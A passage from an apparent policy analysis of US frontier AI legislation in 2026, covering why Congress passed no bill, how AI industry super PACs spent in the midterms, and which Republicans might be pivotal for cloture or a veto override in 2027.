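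Some of the industry's election money also supported Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The Revolving Door Project reports that the Republican arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $259,682 supporting him. The donors may have liked his support for preemption more than the bill's safety duties, but they evidently did not treat him as an opponent.

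### Why no bill reached the floor

The calendar is the best-documented reason nothing passed in September. The House was due to recess that week until after the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that it would not act on AI first. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but Obernolte doubted that a few more weeks would help (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited the tight schedule and other priorities, but said he also saw no AI proposal ready for a vote.

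The Hawley and Blumenthal bill waited for about a year, and lack of time cannot explain the delay. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, found that there was still no consensus bill in late November, after the campaign had ended. Obernolte and Trahan had released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, and by early December members had also proposed the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none of the three had become law. The Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper was already asking candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their agenda for the first day of the new Congress.

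The approaching election also gave Democrats a reason to wait, because if they won control they could write a bill closer to what they wanted. In June, Representative Ted Lieu, a leader of the House Democrats' AI commission, said the commission was preparing a framework for "when Democrats are in control next year". By October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would rush a bill through the lame-duck session. A plausible inference is that this made Democratic senators less willing to compromise, since a weak law passed in 2026 would have become the new status quo.

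President Trump's opposition explains the lack of action in the House better than it explains the breakdown of the Senate talks, though its effect is hard to establish. In September he called warnings about AI taking over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. His opposition mattered because 60 Senate votes would not have been enough to override a veto. Johnson took a similar line, saying AI companies could regulate themselves, though he also said "we may need to do something". Thune, however, kept working on his bill and said Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails.

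Preemption was probably the main reason that so many House Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs gave it as their reason for disliking the bill. In the Senate it was one dispute among several, and Thune did not include it in his two main sticking points. Cantwell's objection depended on how strong the federal rules were, so stricter testing might have made preemption easier for her to accept. But stricter testing could have lost Republican votes, so the senators had to settle testing and preemption together.

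There is less evidence about rivalry between committees. Faisal, citing a New York Times report, blames fights over which committee should lead. Scalise's preference for Guthrie over Obernolte is consistent with that, and the FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). But Faisal goes too far in saying that these fights, not policy, were the obstacle, because members disagreed openly about testing, federal rules and state laws. In the Senate, Cruz and Thune were working together, so committee rivalry does not explain the standstill there.

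Industry pressure is the hardest cause to assess. The companies' access to party leaders and their attempts to shape the bills are documented, but there is no public evidence that a company asked Thune, Cruz or Johnson to stop one. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted some federal law, which fits the earlier example of a developer facing costly state rules. The industry may have influenced the outcome mainly through the bills' terms. If company lobbying led Republicans to insist on preemption and optional testing, it helped make the Senate bill unacceptable to Democrats, even though the companies wanted a law. But Republican senators could have reached those positions on their own, since many already preferred industry-led rules. Fear of the industry's election spending could also have influenced members, but their stated objections give no direct evidence of it.

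## Where the AI industry's money went in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), which uses White's data. Most of the money went into primaries, including more than $20 million into one House primary in Manhattan. Very little went into the close general election races that decided which party would control Congress. The industry spent on both sides of the regulation debate.

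### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had also helped fund Fairshake, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records. The network wants light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws.

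Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it go to elections, though the gift may have freed other donors' money for election work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

The table uses fundraising totals that the networks announced themselves, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

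| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Announced fundraising | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Spending by the end of June | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| General election spending by October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

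The two networks are closer on policy than their spending against each other suggests. Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul had weakened its penalties and reporting requirements, CNBC found. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". So the networks disagree mainly about how strong federal rules must be before they replace state ones. Maria Cantwell had the same concern about the Senate bill.

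A divided industry should make regulation easier to pass, as it may have in 2009, when Philip Morris supported a particular tobacco bill. Public First's donors, by contrast, want a strong bill and might well spend money to stop a weak one that overrode state laws.

Meta funded super PACs to shape state AI policy in Texas and California and backed another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By June 22, a public tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, had recorded $1.9 million in spending by Meta's groups, compared with $26.3 million by Leading the Future and $18.9 million by Public First. Keeping state laws weak would also give companies less reason to accept a federal one.

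### Lobbying and direct gifts

Direct gifts are a minor part of the industry's election money because the law limits them. A company's PAC that gave the $10,000 maximum to all 535 members of Congress would spend $5.35 million, less than Leading the Future spent against one House candidate.

The totals for individual members show a similar gap. White's *Election results* lists direct gifts from crypto and AI donors alongside super PAC support. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, received $105,100 in direct gifts and $512,385 in super PAC support. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, received $326,784 in direct gifts and $2.8 million in super PAC support. Much of this money probably had little to do with AI, because both members sit on the House Financial Services Committee, which handles crypto bills.

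The biggest companies spend much more on lobbying than on elections. The large platforms and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying in 2021 and most of 2022, more than AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole 2026 cycle. Lobbyists can also approach a committee chair in the week the chair is deciding whether to schedule a bill, when an election ad would be of little use. But it is impossible to tell from lobbying reports how much of the spending was aimed at pivotal legislators.

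### Mostly primaries and safe seats

By late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Sledge calculated on October 29 that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent about $59 million by then, so 5% would be roughly $3 million. The final share was probably higher, because some money came later and smaller groups also spent. AI groups spent around $8 million, including some primary money, in the close races that White and Stan describe, which is still only about a tenth of the $79 million.

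The crypto industry spent its money very differently. White found that crypto and AI groups together put nearly three-quarters of their general election money into competitive races, but that was mostly because of the crypto industry's campaign against Sherrod Brown.

Among competitive general elections, the AI industry spent the most in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts spending by two super PACs linked to Leading the Future at $4.8 million. White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money across Graham's primary runoff and the general election. The industry may have thought the seat was safe when it began spending, because South Carolina usually elects Republicans and the industry had already backed Graham in the runoff.

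Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. For example, Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. The network also spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. These results are weak evidence of whether the ads worked, because Democrats did well across the country.

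### The primary against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. The district is safely Democratic, so the June primary effectively chose its next representative. Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed. Public First spent even more to support him.

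Published totals for the race differ because they cover different dates and groups.

| Source and date | What the figure covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, data to June 22 | The most spent on any single candidate, almost certainly Bores | $18.9 million |
| CNBC, July 9 | Leading the Future's spending against Bores | About $8 million |
| Sledge, October 29 | Both networks, for and against Bores | $21.3 million |
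| Stan, November 5 | Leading the Future against Bores | More than $8.1 million |
| Stan, November 5 | Public First for Bores | About $15 million |

Stan's two figures add up to about $23 million, nearly $2 million more than Sledge's total, possibly because some counts include allied groups. Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* shows that two of these groups, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, spent $370,000 supporting Bores between June 18 and 22, which is too little to explain the whole difference. By any of these counts, about two-fifths of the money the two networks spent on primaries went to this race.

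Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that a backlash against the ads had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin also took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate the result as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. He may be right, but the network might also have stayed quiet because claiming credit would have drawn more criticism.

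### Were the donors buying pivotal votes?

Donors who wanted to decide a bill's fate would probably spend most of their money on sitting members who could vote either way, and on the leaders and committee chairs who schedule bills. Some of the money fits this pattern. Leading the Future spent roughly $260,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, and its Democratic arm spent about $36,000 on mail for Yvette Clarke of New York in mid-June. Both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most AI legislation.

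A conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 to help re-elect Senator Susan Collins, the Maine Republican whose vote mattered in the fights over Dodd-Frank and the AI moratorium. She lost to the Democrat Troy Jackson.

These are small sums compared with the $21.3 million the networks spent on Bores, who had never served in Congress. Much of the other money also supported people who were not yet members. In late June, American Mission spent about $616,000 on Thomas Feely in a Republican primary for a House seat in Arizona. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that at least seven candidates for Congress in Texas received more than $2.8 million in total from AI super PACs. One of them, an Austin lawyer named Gober, was running for the seat of Michael McCaul, who was retiring.

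The networks spent most of their money before the main Senate bill had a settled text, and members' left-right positions are a poor guide to their views on AI. Even a donor who wanted to fund only pivotal senators would therefore have had trouble identifying them in the spring of 2026.

Super PAC spending therefore doesn't look like an attempt to win a particular vote in Congress. The companies could still have tried to win one through lobbying, which they can direct at a few members once a bill is under negotiation.

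### Choosing future members

Donors get much more influence over who holds a safe seat by spending in the primary, because the winner will almost certainly win in November and may stay in Congress for many years. In February, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described Leading the Future's donors as "looking to stack Congress with allies". Concentrating on primaries fits that aim well, and Sledge found that most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt.

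By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Excluding the money it spent against Bores, the group spent about $570,000 per candidate, a small amount for a possible long-term ally.

Like Fairshake, the network may have supported candidates who were already ahead, so its win rate does not show that its spending decided the races. The industry did worse when it put more of its money into hard races. In March, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

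If the money changed the result in five of those 25 primaries, those five votes would rarely matter on the House floor, but they could matter in committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29–24 for the AI moratorium, so three members switching sides would have reversed the result. New members usually have to wait for a seat on such a powerful committee, though, so this influence would take years to develop.

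The Intercept quotes Sledge as suggesting that the goal may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop regulation may be as useful as those who can pass laws. An industry might also support people who are far from the 60th vote in the Senate, because a friendly member with a safe seat may eventually gain the power to block bills.

Leading the Future spent roughly $10 million on the general election, but most of it went to candidates who were going to win anyway, so a wish to influence who got elected cannot explain the spending. In early July, for instance, American Mission spent about $253,000 on Kevin Hern, the Republican candidate for an Oklahoma Senate seat. A wish to reward allies or gain access explains such spending better, and the pattern also fits Chamon and Kaplan's prediction about safe seats.

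### Deterring others by example

The campaign against Bores is the best evidence that the industry wanted to make an example of someone. His opponent also supported AI safety, so the more than $8 million that Leading the Future spent was unlikely to change how the district's representative would vote on a frontier AI bill. The spending makes more sense as a warning to state legislators and members of Congress.

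Another good explanation is that the spending was meant to keep a hardworking opponent out of the House. Bores had helped write a major AI law and could have become one of the most active members on the subject. Lasher might vote the same way but put less work into it. If donors often aim to influence legislators' effort rather than their votes, as Hall and Wayman argue, keeping Bores out could have been worth the cost even if the spending frightened nobody else.

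Some Democrats seem to have received the message not to upset AI lobbyists. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a warning that in many cases it would be "easier to say nothing". Such silence would be hard to detect in voting records, especially since no frontier AI bill reached the floor.

But many other candidates were not deterred. Before the election, the advocacy group Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies accountable (*The AI Election*, 2026). Some ads attacked candidates for receiving the industry's help. One in North Carolina's 1st District attacked the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, for her support from an AI super PAC. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 on Buckhout in the primary, and Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her, according to White. She lost to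 the Democrat, Don Davis.

Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and its count includes ads about data centers and the cost of living, so the count overstates how many candidates campaigned on AI safety. It still shows that candidates did not generally consider criticizing the industry too dangerous.

Guardrails Alliance also commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Candidates who believed the poll had reason to see the industry's support as a burden, although people often say this about unpopular donors and then vote for their party anyway.

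Public First weakened the threat by spending to defend Bores. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, no rival group responds to an attack. A candidate has much less to lose by defying the threat if a rival group will match or exceed the attacker's spending. Bores still lost, so the next candidate can't count on such support being enough.

Leading the Future's threats also depended on its donors, who were losing interest by the autumn. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". Employees had pushed for this, according to internal messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Days later, Sam Altman told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working,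 which *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) took as an admission of failure. Altman also had an interest in distancing OpenAI from an unpopular campaign, so his remark is weak evidence about what the money had achieved.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to pay for two more attacks on the scale of the one against Bores but not enough to credibly threaten dozens of members at once.

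Deterrence therefore explains the industry's most expensive race fairly well, while the aim of choosing future members explains most of its other primary spending. These motives can overlap, since an attack that keeps one critic out of Congress may discourage another from running. A better test of deterrence would compare members who still had primaries ahead of them after June with those whose primaries were over. If deterrence worked, the first group should have become quieter about AI safety.

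### What campaign records leave out

The networks' announced fundraising totals don't match their federal filings. Leading the Future's super PAC reported raising $50.1 million in 2025, while the network said early in 2026 that it had raised more than $125 million (Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026)). By April the announced figure was $140 million.

White's total for congressional spending by all AI super PACs was $79 million. Public First had spent nearly $19 million of that by June 22, so Leading the Future's share was at most about $60 million. Even with the $20 million it had left, about $60 million of the announced money is unexplained. Some could have gone to state races, nonprofit advertising and staff, and some may have been promised but never paid.

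Much of the spending that the networks did report is also hard to trace. Leading the Future's two party arms paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for advertising, consulting and other work. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May that this hid the businesses that did the work. Leading the Future has called its methods legal, and the FEC lacked enough commissioners to act on the complaint, Bot Mutiny reports. The payments don't hide who paid for the work, so they are less of a problem for identifying the industry's aims.

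Undisclosed donors are a bigger problem, because the split between supporters and opponents of strict rules could look quite different if some of them are large companies. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counted more than $30 million from undisclosed donors as of June 22. Public First Action does not publish its donors, although Anthropic disclosed its own gift and Carson said employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also contributed.

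Names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values do not mention AI, and neither did many of the ads. This can help a donor support friendly candidates without alerting voters, but it is less useful for frightening politicians, who need to know whom not to offend. However, politicians and their staff can follow the filings more closely than most voters do, so a super PAC with a vague name may still hide its purpose from the public while making it clear to Congress.

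## Who could pass or block an AI safety law in the Congress of 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but they will not have the votes to pass an AI safety law alone. They will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, which is four short of the 60 needed for cloture. The House count is less certain, but Stevenson cites a November NBC News estimate of 259 Democrats to 176 Republicans. If President Trump vetoes a bill, Democrats will need far more than four Republican senators to override him.

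The Senate count is settled, but any claim about who would be pivotal on an AI bill is a forecast, because none of the leading bills has had a roll-call vote.

### Four Republicans or eleven

The table assumes that every Democrat votes yes, every seat is filled and every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House passage by simple majority | 218 | None |
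| Senate cloture | 60 | 4 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 11 |
| House override of a veto | 290 | About 31 |

The situation in 2027 resembles the earlier worked example with a conservative president. For a bill that tightens the rules on AI companies, the filibuster pivot is the 60th senator counting from the most liberal and the veto pivot is the 67th, and both will be Republicans.

A bill that loosens the rules, such as one that only overrides state laws, would need the votes of all 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats to reach 60 in the Senate. A repeat of the 2025 moratorium is therefore unlikely, even if Democratic leaders were willing to schedule it.

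Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Newsweek that influence would move "from individual holdouts to groups of them". John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who has often crossed party lines, can no longer decide a simple-majority vote by himself. But if he voted against cloture, Democrats would need five Republicans instead of four.

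Democrats could also lose votes on the left. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence outright, and a senator with that view might refuse to support a weaker bill, as Russ Feingold did with the 2010 banking reform bill.

A Republican senator who misses a cloture vote doesn't help a bill's supporters. An override, however, takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so Republicans who like a bill but don't want to vote against Trump could help by staying away. Three absent Republicans help about as much as two who vote yes. For example, with nine Republicans in favor and three absent, an override would succeed by 65 to 32.

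### The three bills on offer

Three frontier AI bills appeared in the last weeks of 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3 lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress and may change the text first.

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

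The draft also addresses recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing office, could require meaningful human oversight and make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

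Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards but adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
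| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead sponsors | Jacobs, Beyer and one Republican, Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Control over release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | The developer needs approval first | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

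The SAFE AI Act is the strictest, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Trump signed it in July 2027, most of its rules would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. The delay might reassure Democrats who don't want to give Trump's officials more power over AI companies, though not completely, because the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

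### What dropping preemption does to the vote

None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act did. This should make it easier to keep Democrats united.

It could also lose votes. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin as the July bill's four cosponsors. In a release from the office of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that bill, Peters, a California Democrat, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of 50 state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the state moratorium, said there would be no effective national framework unless Maria Cantwell got serious about preempting state laws on frontier models.

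Not all Republicans agree with Thierer. Maloy said in a statement that the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Republican governors who opposed the moratorium in 2025 might say the same. So preemption would probably win over some Republicans but lose others, along with many Democrats.

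AI companies have more reason to fight these bills than they had to fight the July version. A developer facing costly state laws saves money if a federal law overrides them but pays more if it adds to them.

As a compromise, Congress could override state laws on one narrow subject, such as how developers test models, and leave states free to act on everything else. The July bill took a similar approach and many Democrats rejected it, so the federal rules would have to be stronger this time.

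### What the government can already do

If Congress passes nothing, the most capable models will still face some government control. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the current approach.

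The administration had been moving in this direction since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. For months before that, officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and mostly tried to preempt state safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026). In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

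State laws are also part of the status quo. California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go further. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in November that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the recommendations in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

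Federal control depends heavily on case-by-case decisions by officials, so it could be strict for one model and almost absent for the next. This makes it hard to place the status quo at one point on a line.

That uncertainty could help a bill. Suppose a senator's ideal policy is 60 on a scale where lower numbers mean stricter rules, and the senator's loss from any other policy is the square of its distance from 60, as in Snyder's model. If the status quo were reliably at 60, the senator would reject any bill. But if the senator expects federal control to be at 40 half the time and at 80 the other half, the expected loss is 400, and any predictable law between 40 and 80 would be at least as good.

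The argument works only if the law makes policy more predictable. A law that lets the Commerce Secretary block models at will might just confirm the discretion officials already use. Standards set in advance, or a right to go to court, would do more to win over a senator who dislikes the current uncertainty.

A new law could also weaken the government's existing powers. Hashim says Anthropic's leaked draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. Members who want strict rules therefore also have to check which existing powers a bill would remove.

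### Whether Trump would sign

Trump's signature would spare supporters an override, and with it the need for seven more Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

His statements on AI regulation have varied. In September he dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

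The administration's actions suggest that the president accepts some control over AI companies when his own officials exercise it. He would probably be less willing to let Congress set binding rules, and he has long wanted one national standard in place of state laws. So he seems likely to veto the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act in their current form. He would be more likely to sign a narrower bill that preempts some state laws.

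This forecast is based on remarks that changed within weeks. Unlike President George H. W. Bush in the 1989 minimum wage fight, Trump has not announced a limit on what he will accept, so his allies in Congress can't be sure what he would sign either.

A serious accident could quickly change his position. Election forecaster Nate Silver predicted in November, with "medium confidence", that one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would rapidly change what politicians consider acceptable. Lawmakers with a bill ready would then be in a much better position than those who had to start drafting one.

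### The usual ranking of Republican senators

The most obvious candidates for the 60th vote have left the Senate. Susan Collins lost her seat, and Thom Tillis did not run again. Among the remaining Republicans, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is usually closest to the Democrats. The next closest are several fairly conventional conservatives, including Chuck Grassley of Iowa, John Hoeven of North Dakota, Jerry Moran of Kansas, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, Todd Young of Indiana and John Curtis of Utah. Their order depends on how ideology is measured. A left-right ranking would probably put the 60th senator in this group and the 67th not far beyond it.

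For a frontier AI bill, however, a senator's AI record is probably a better guide than general ideology, and it produces a different list of senators.

| Senator | Usual left-right place among Republicans | AI record | Next election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lisa Murkowski | Closest to Democrats | Voted to remove the state-law moratorium, as nearly everyone did | 2028 |
| Jerry Moran | Toward the center | Cosponsored a 2024 bill on extreme risks from frontier models | 2028 |
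| Todd Young | Toward the center | Worked with Cantwell on a 2024 bill to support AI safety standards | 2028 |
| John Curtis | Toward the center | Wrote a bill with Schiff to protect children from AI chatbots | 2030 |
| John Thune | Near the middle | Negotiated a frontier AI bill with Democrats in 2026 | 2028 |
| John Kennedy | More conservative | Wrote a bill requiring companies to have a kill switch | 2028 |
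| Jim Banks | More conservative | Wrote a bill with Schiff on sharing information about AI security threats | 2030 |
| Josh Hawley | More conservative | Wrote a bill with Richard Blumenthal for federal tests of advanced AI | 2030 |
| Rand Paul | Among the most conservative | Opposed the moratorium early | 2028 |

Hawley shows the difference between the lists most clearly. He is well to the right of the 60th senator on most issues, but his support for federal testing makes him a good candidate to be among the first four Republicans to back a strict bill. Marsha Blackburn might have been another, but she ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026 and may not be in the Senate.

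Kennedy also moves up. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy's bill, Hawley's and Sanders's had no timetable for a vote in September. But a kill switch controlled by the company is much milder than a license, so Kennedy's bill is only weak evidence that he would vote for the MONITOR Act.

Moran's record on AI safety is stronger than his general reputation suggests. The bill he cosponsored in 2024, with Mitt Romney and three members of the Democratic caucus, would have set up a Commerce Department office to oversee frontier models, which is quite similar in aim to Schiff's proposal. Young's work with Cantwell was mostly on voluntary standards, so it suggests she could negotiate with him but not that he would accept binding rules.

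A senator who wants Washington to leave AI to the states could vote against both a moratorium and federal safety duties. Paul, who is skeptical of most federal regulation, may well do so. Much of the coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium might therefore not support a new federal regulator.

We can learn even less from other records on AI. Members of both parties have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but many concern narrower subjects. Amy Klobuchar and the West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito, for example, have a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud (Steptoe, 2026). A senator can vote for such a bill without losing much support from AI companies. Curtis's chatbot bill aims to protect children rather than to prevent catastrophic risk (Office of Sen. John Curtis, *Curtis, Schiff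 Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*).

Banks's bill is closer to an AI safety law. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), it would help companies share information about foreign "distillation" attacks, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers, and about other frontier AI risks to national security. But most AI companies could support it, since it mainly helps them defend their models.

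None of these senators had publicly backed any of the three bills by early December. It is plausible that Hawley, Moran, Murkowski and either Young or Curtis would support one, giving it exactly four Republicans, but each name is a guess.

### House Republicans and the override

House Republicans matter much less for passing a bill than for overriding a veto. Democrats can lose about 41 of their own members and still have the 218 votes to pass a bill, but an override would need around 31 Republicans, far more than have shown an interest in frontier AI safety.

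Maloy is the most obvious candidate. She had already written her own AI bill in August, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin supported the original FRONTIER Act, but with preemption. Bob Latta of Ohio worked with Schiff and Banks on AI security. Nathaniel Moran of Texas has argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

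Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee in 2026, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Even if all seven of these Republicans return in January and vote to override a veto, Democrats would still be about 24 votes short.

An emergency shutdown power might attract more of them than licensing would. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Guthrie and Kennedy support some form of the idea, and the SAFE AI Act includes emergency halting orders. But members disagree about who should control the switch, and a company is unlikely to use its own switch when it disagrees with the government about the danger.

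### Why the fifth Republican might be cheap

Sarah Binder, who studies legislative gridlock at the Brookings Institution, told Newsweek that a bill written to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. Few senators are near the ideological center, so Democrats would have to move a long way to win the first four, and several others would then be close enough to join. Twelve Republicans would bring the total to 68, one more than needed to override a veto.

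The pivot model shows when she would be right. Suppose the status quo on AI rules is at 90, with lower numbers again meaning stricter rules. If the fourth Republican's ideal is 70, that senator will accept any bill between 50 and 90. If the eleventh Republican's ideal is 74, the range is 58 to 90, so Democrats have to give up only eight points to go from 60 votes to 67. If the eleventh Republican's ideal is 84 instead, the strictest acceptable bill is at 78, and Democrats have to give up 28 points, which is most of what they wanted.

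Binder was talking about legislation in general, and Republican senators may be further apart than usual on AI. Hawley wants mandatory federal testing, while Ted Cruz has proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. These differences make it less likely that a bill with the first four votes will easily win the next seven.

Twelve Republican votes for cloture would not guarantee eleven for an override, because some senators who support a bill will refuse to override their own party's president. A Republican could vote for cloture, later vote to sustain a veto, and say that the bill had been worth debating. Six of the nine senators in the table face voters in 2028 if they run again, and a primary challenger with Trump's support could worry them more than AI money does.

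Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute is more optimistic about overrides. He said coalitions large enough to defeat a veto no longer looked inconceivable, especially for proposals that return authority from the president to Congress. An AI bill could be such a proposal if it replaced informal pressure on companies with rules written by Congress. Such a coalition would find the bill less attractive if it gave the Commerce Secretary broad new powers.

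### The new gatekeepers

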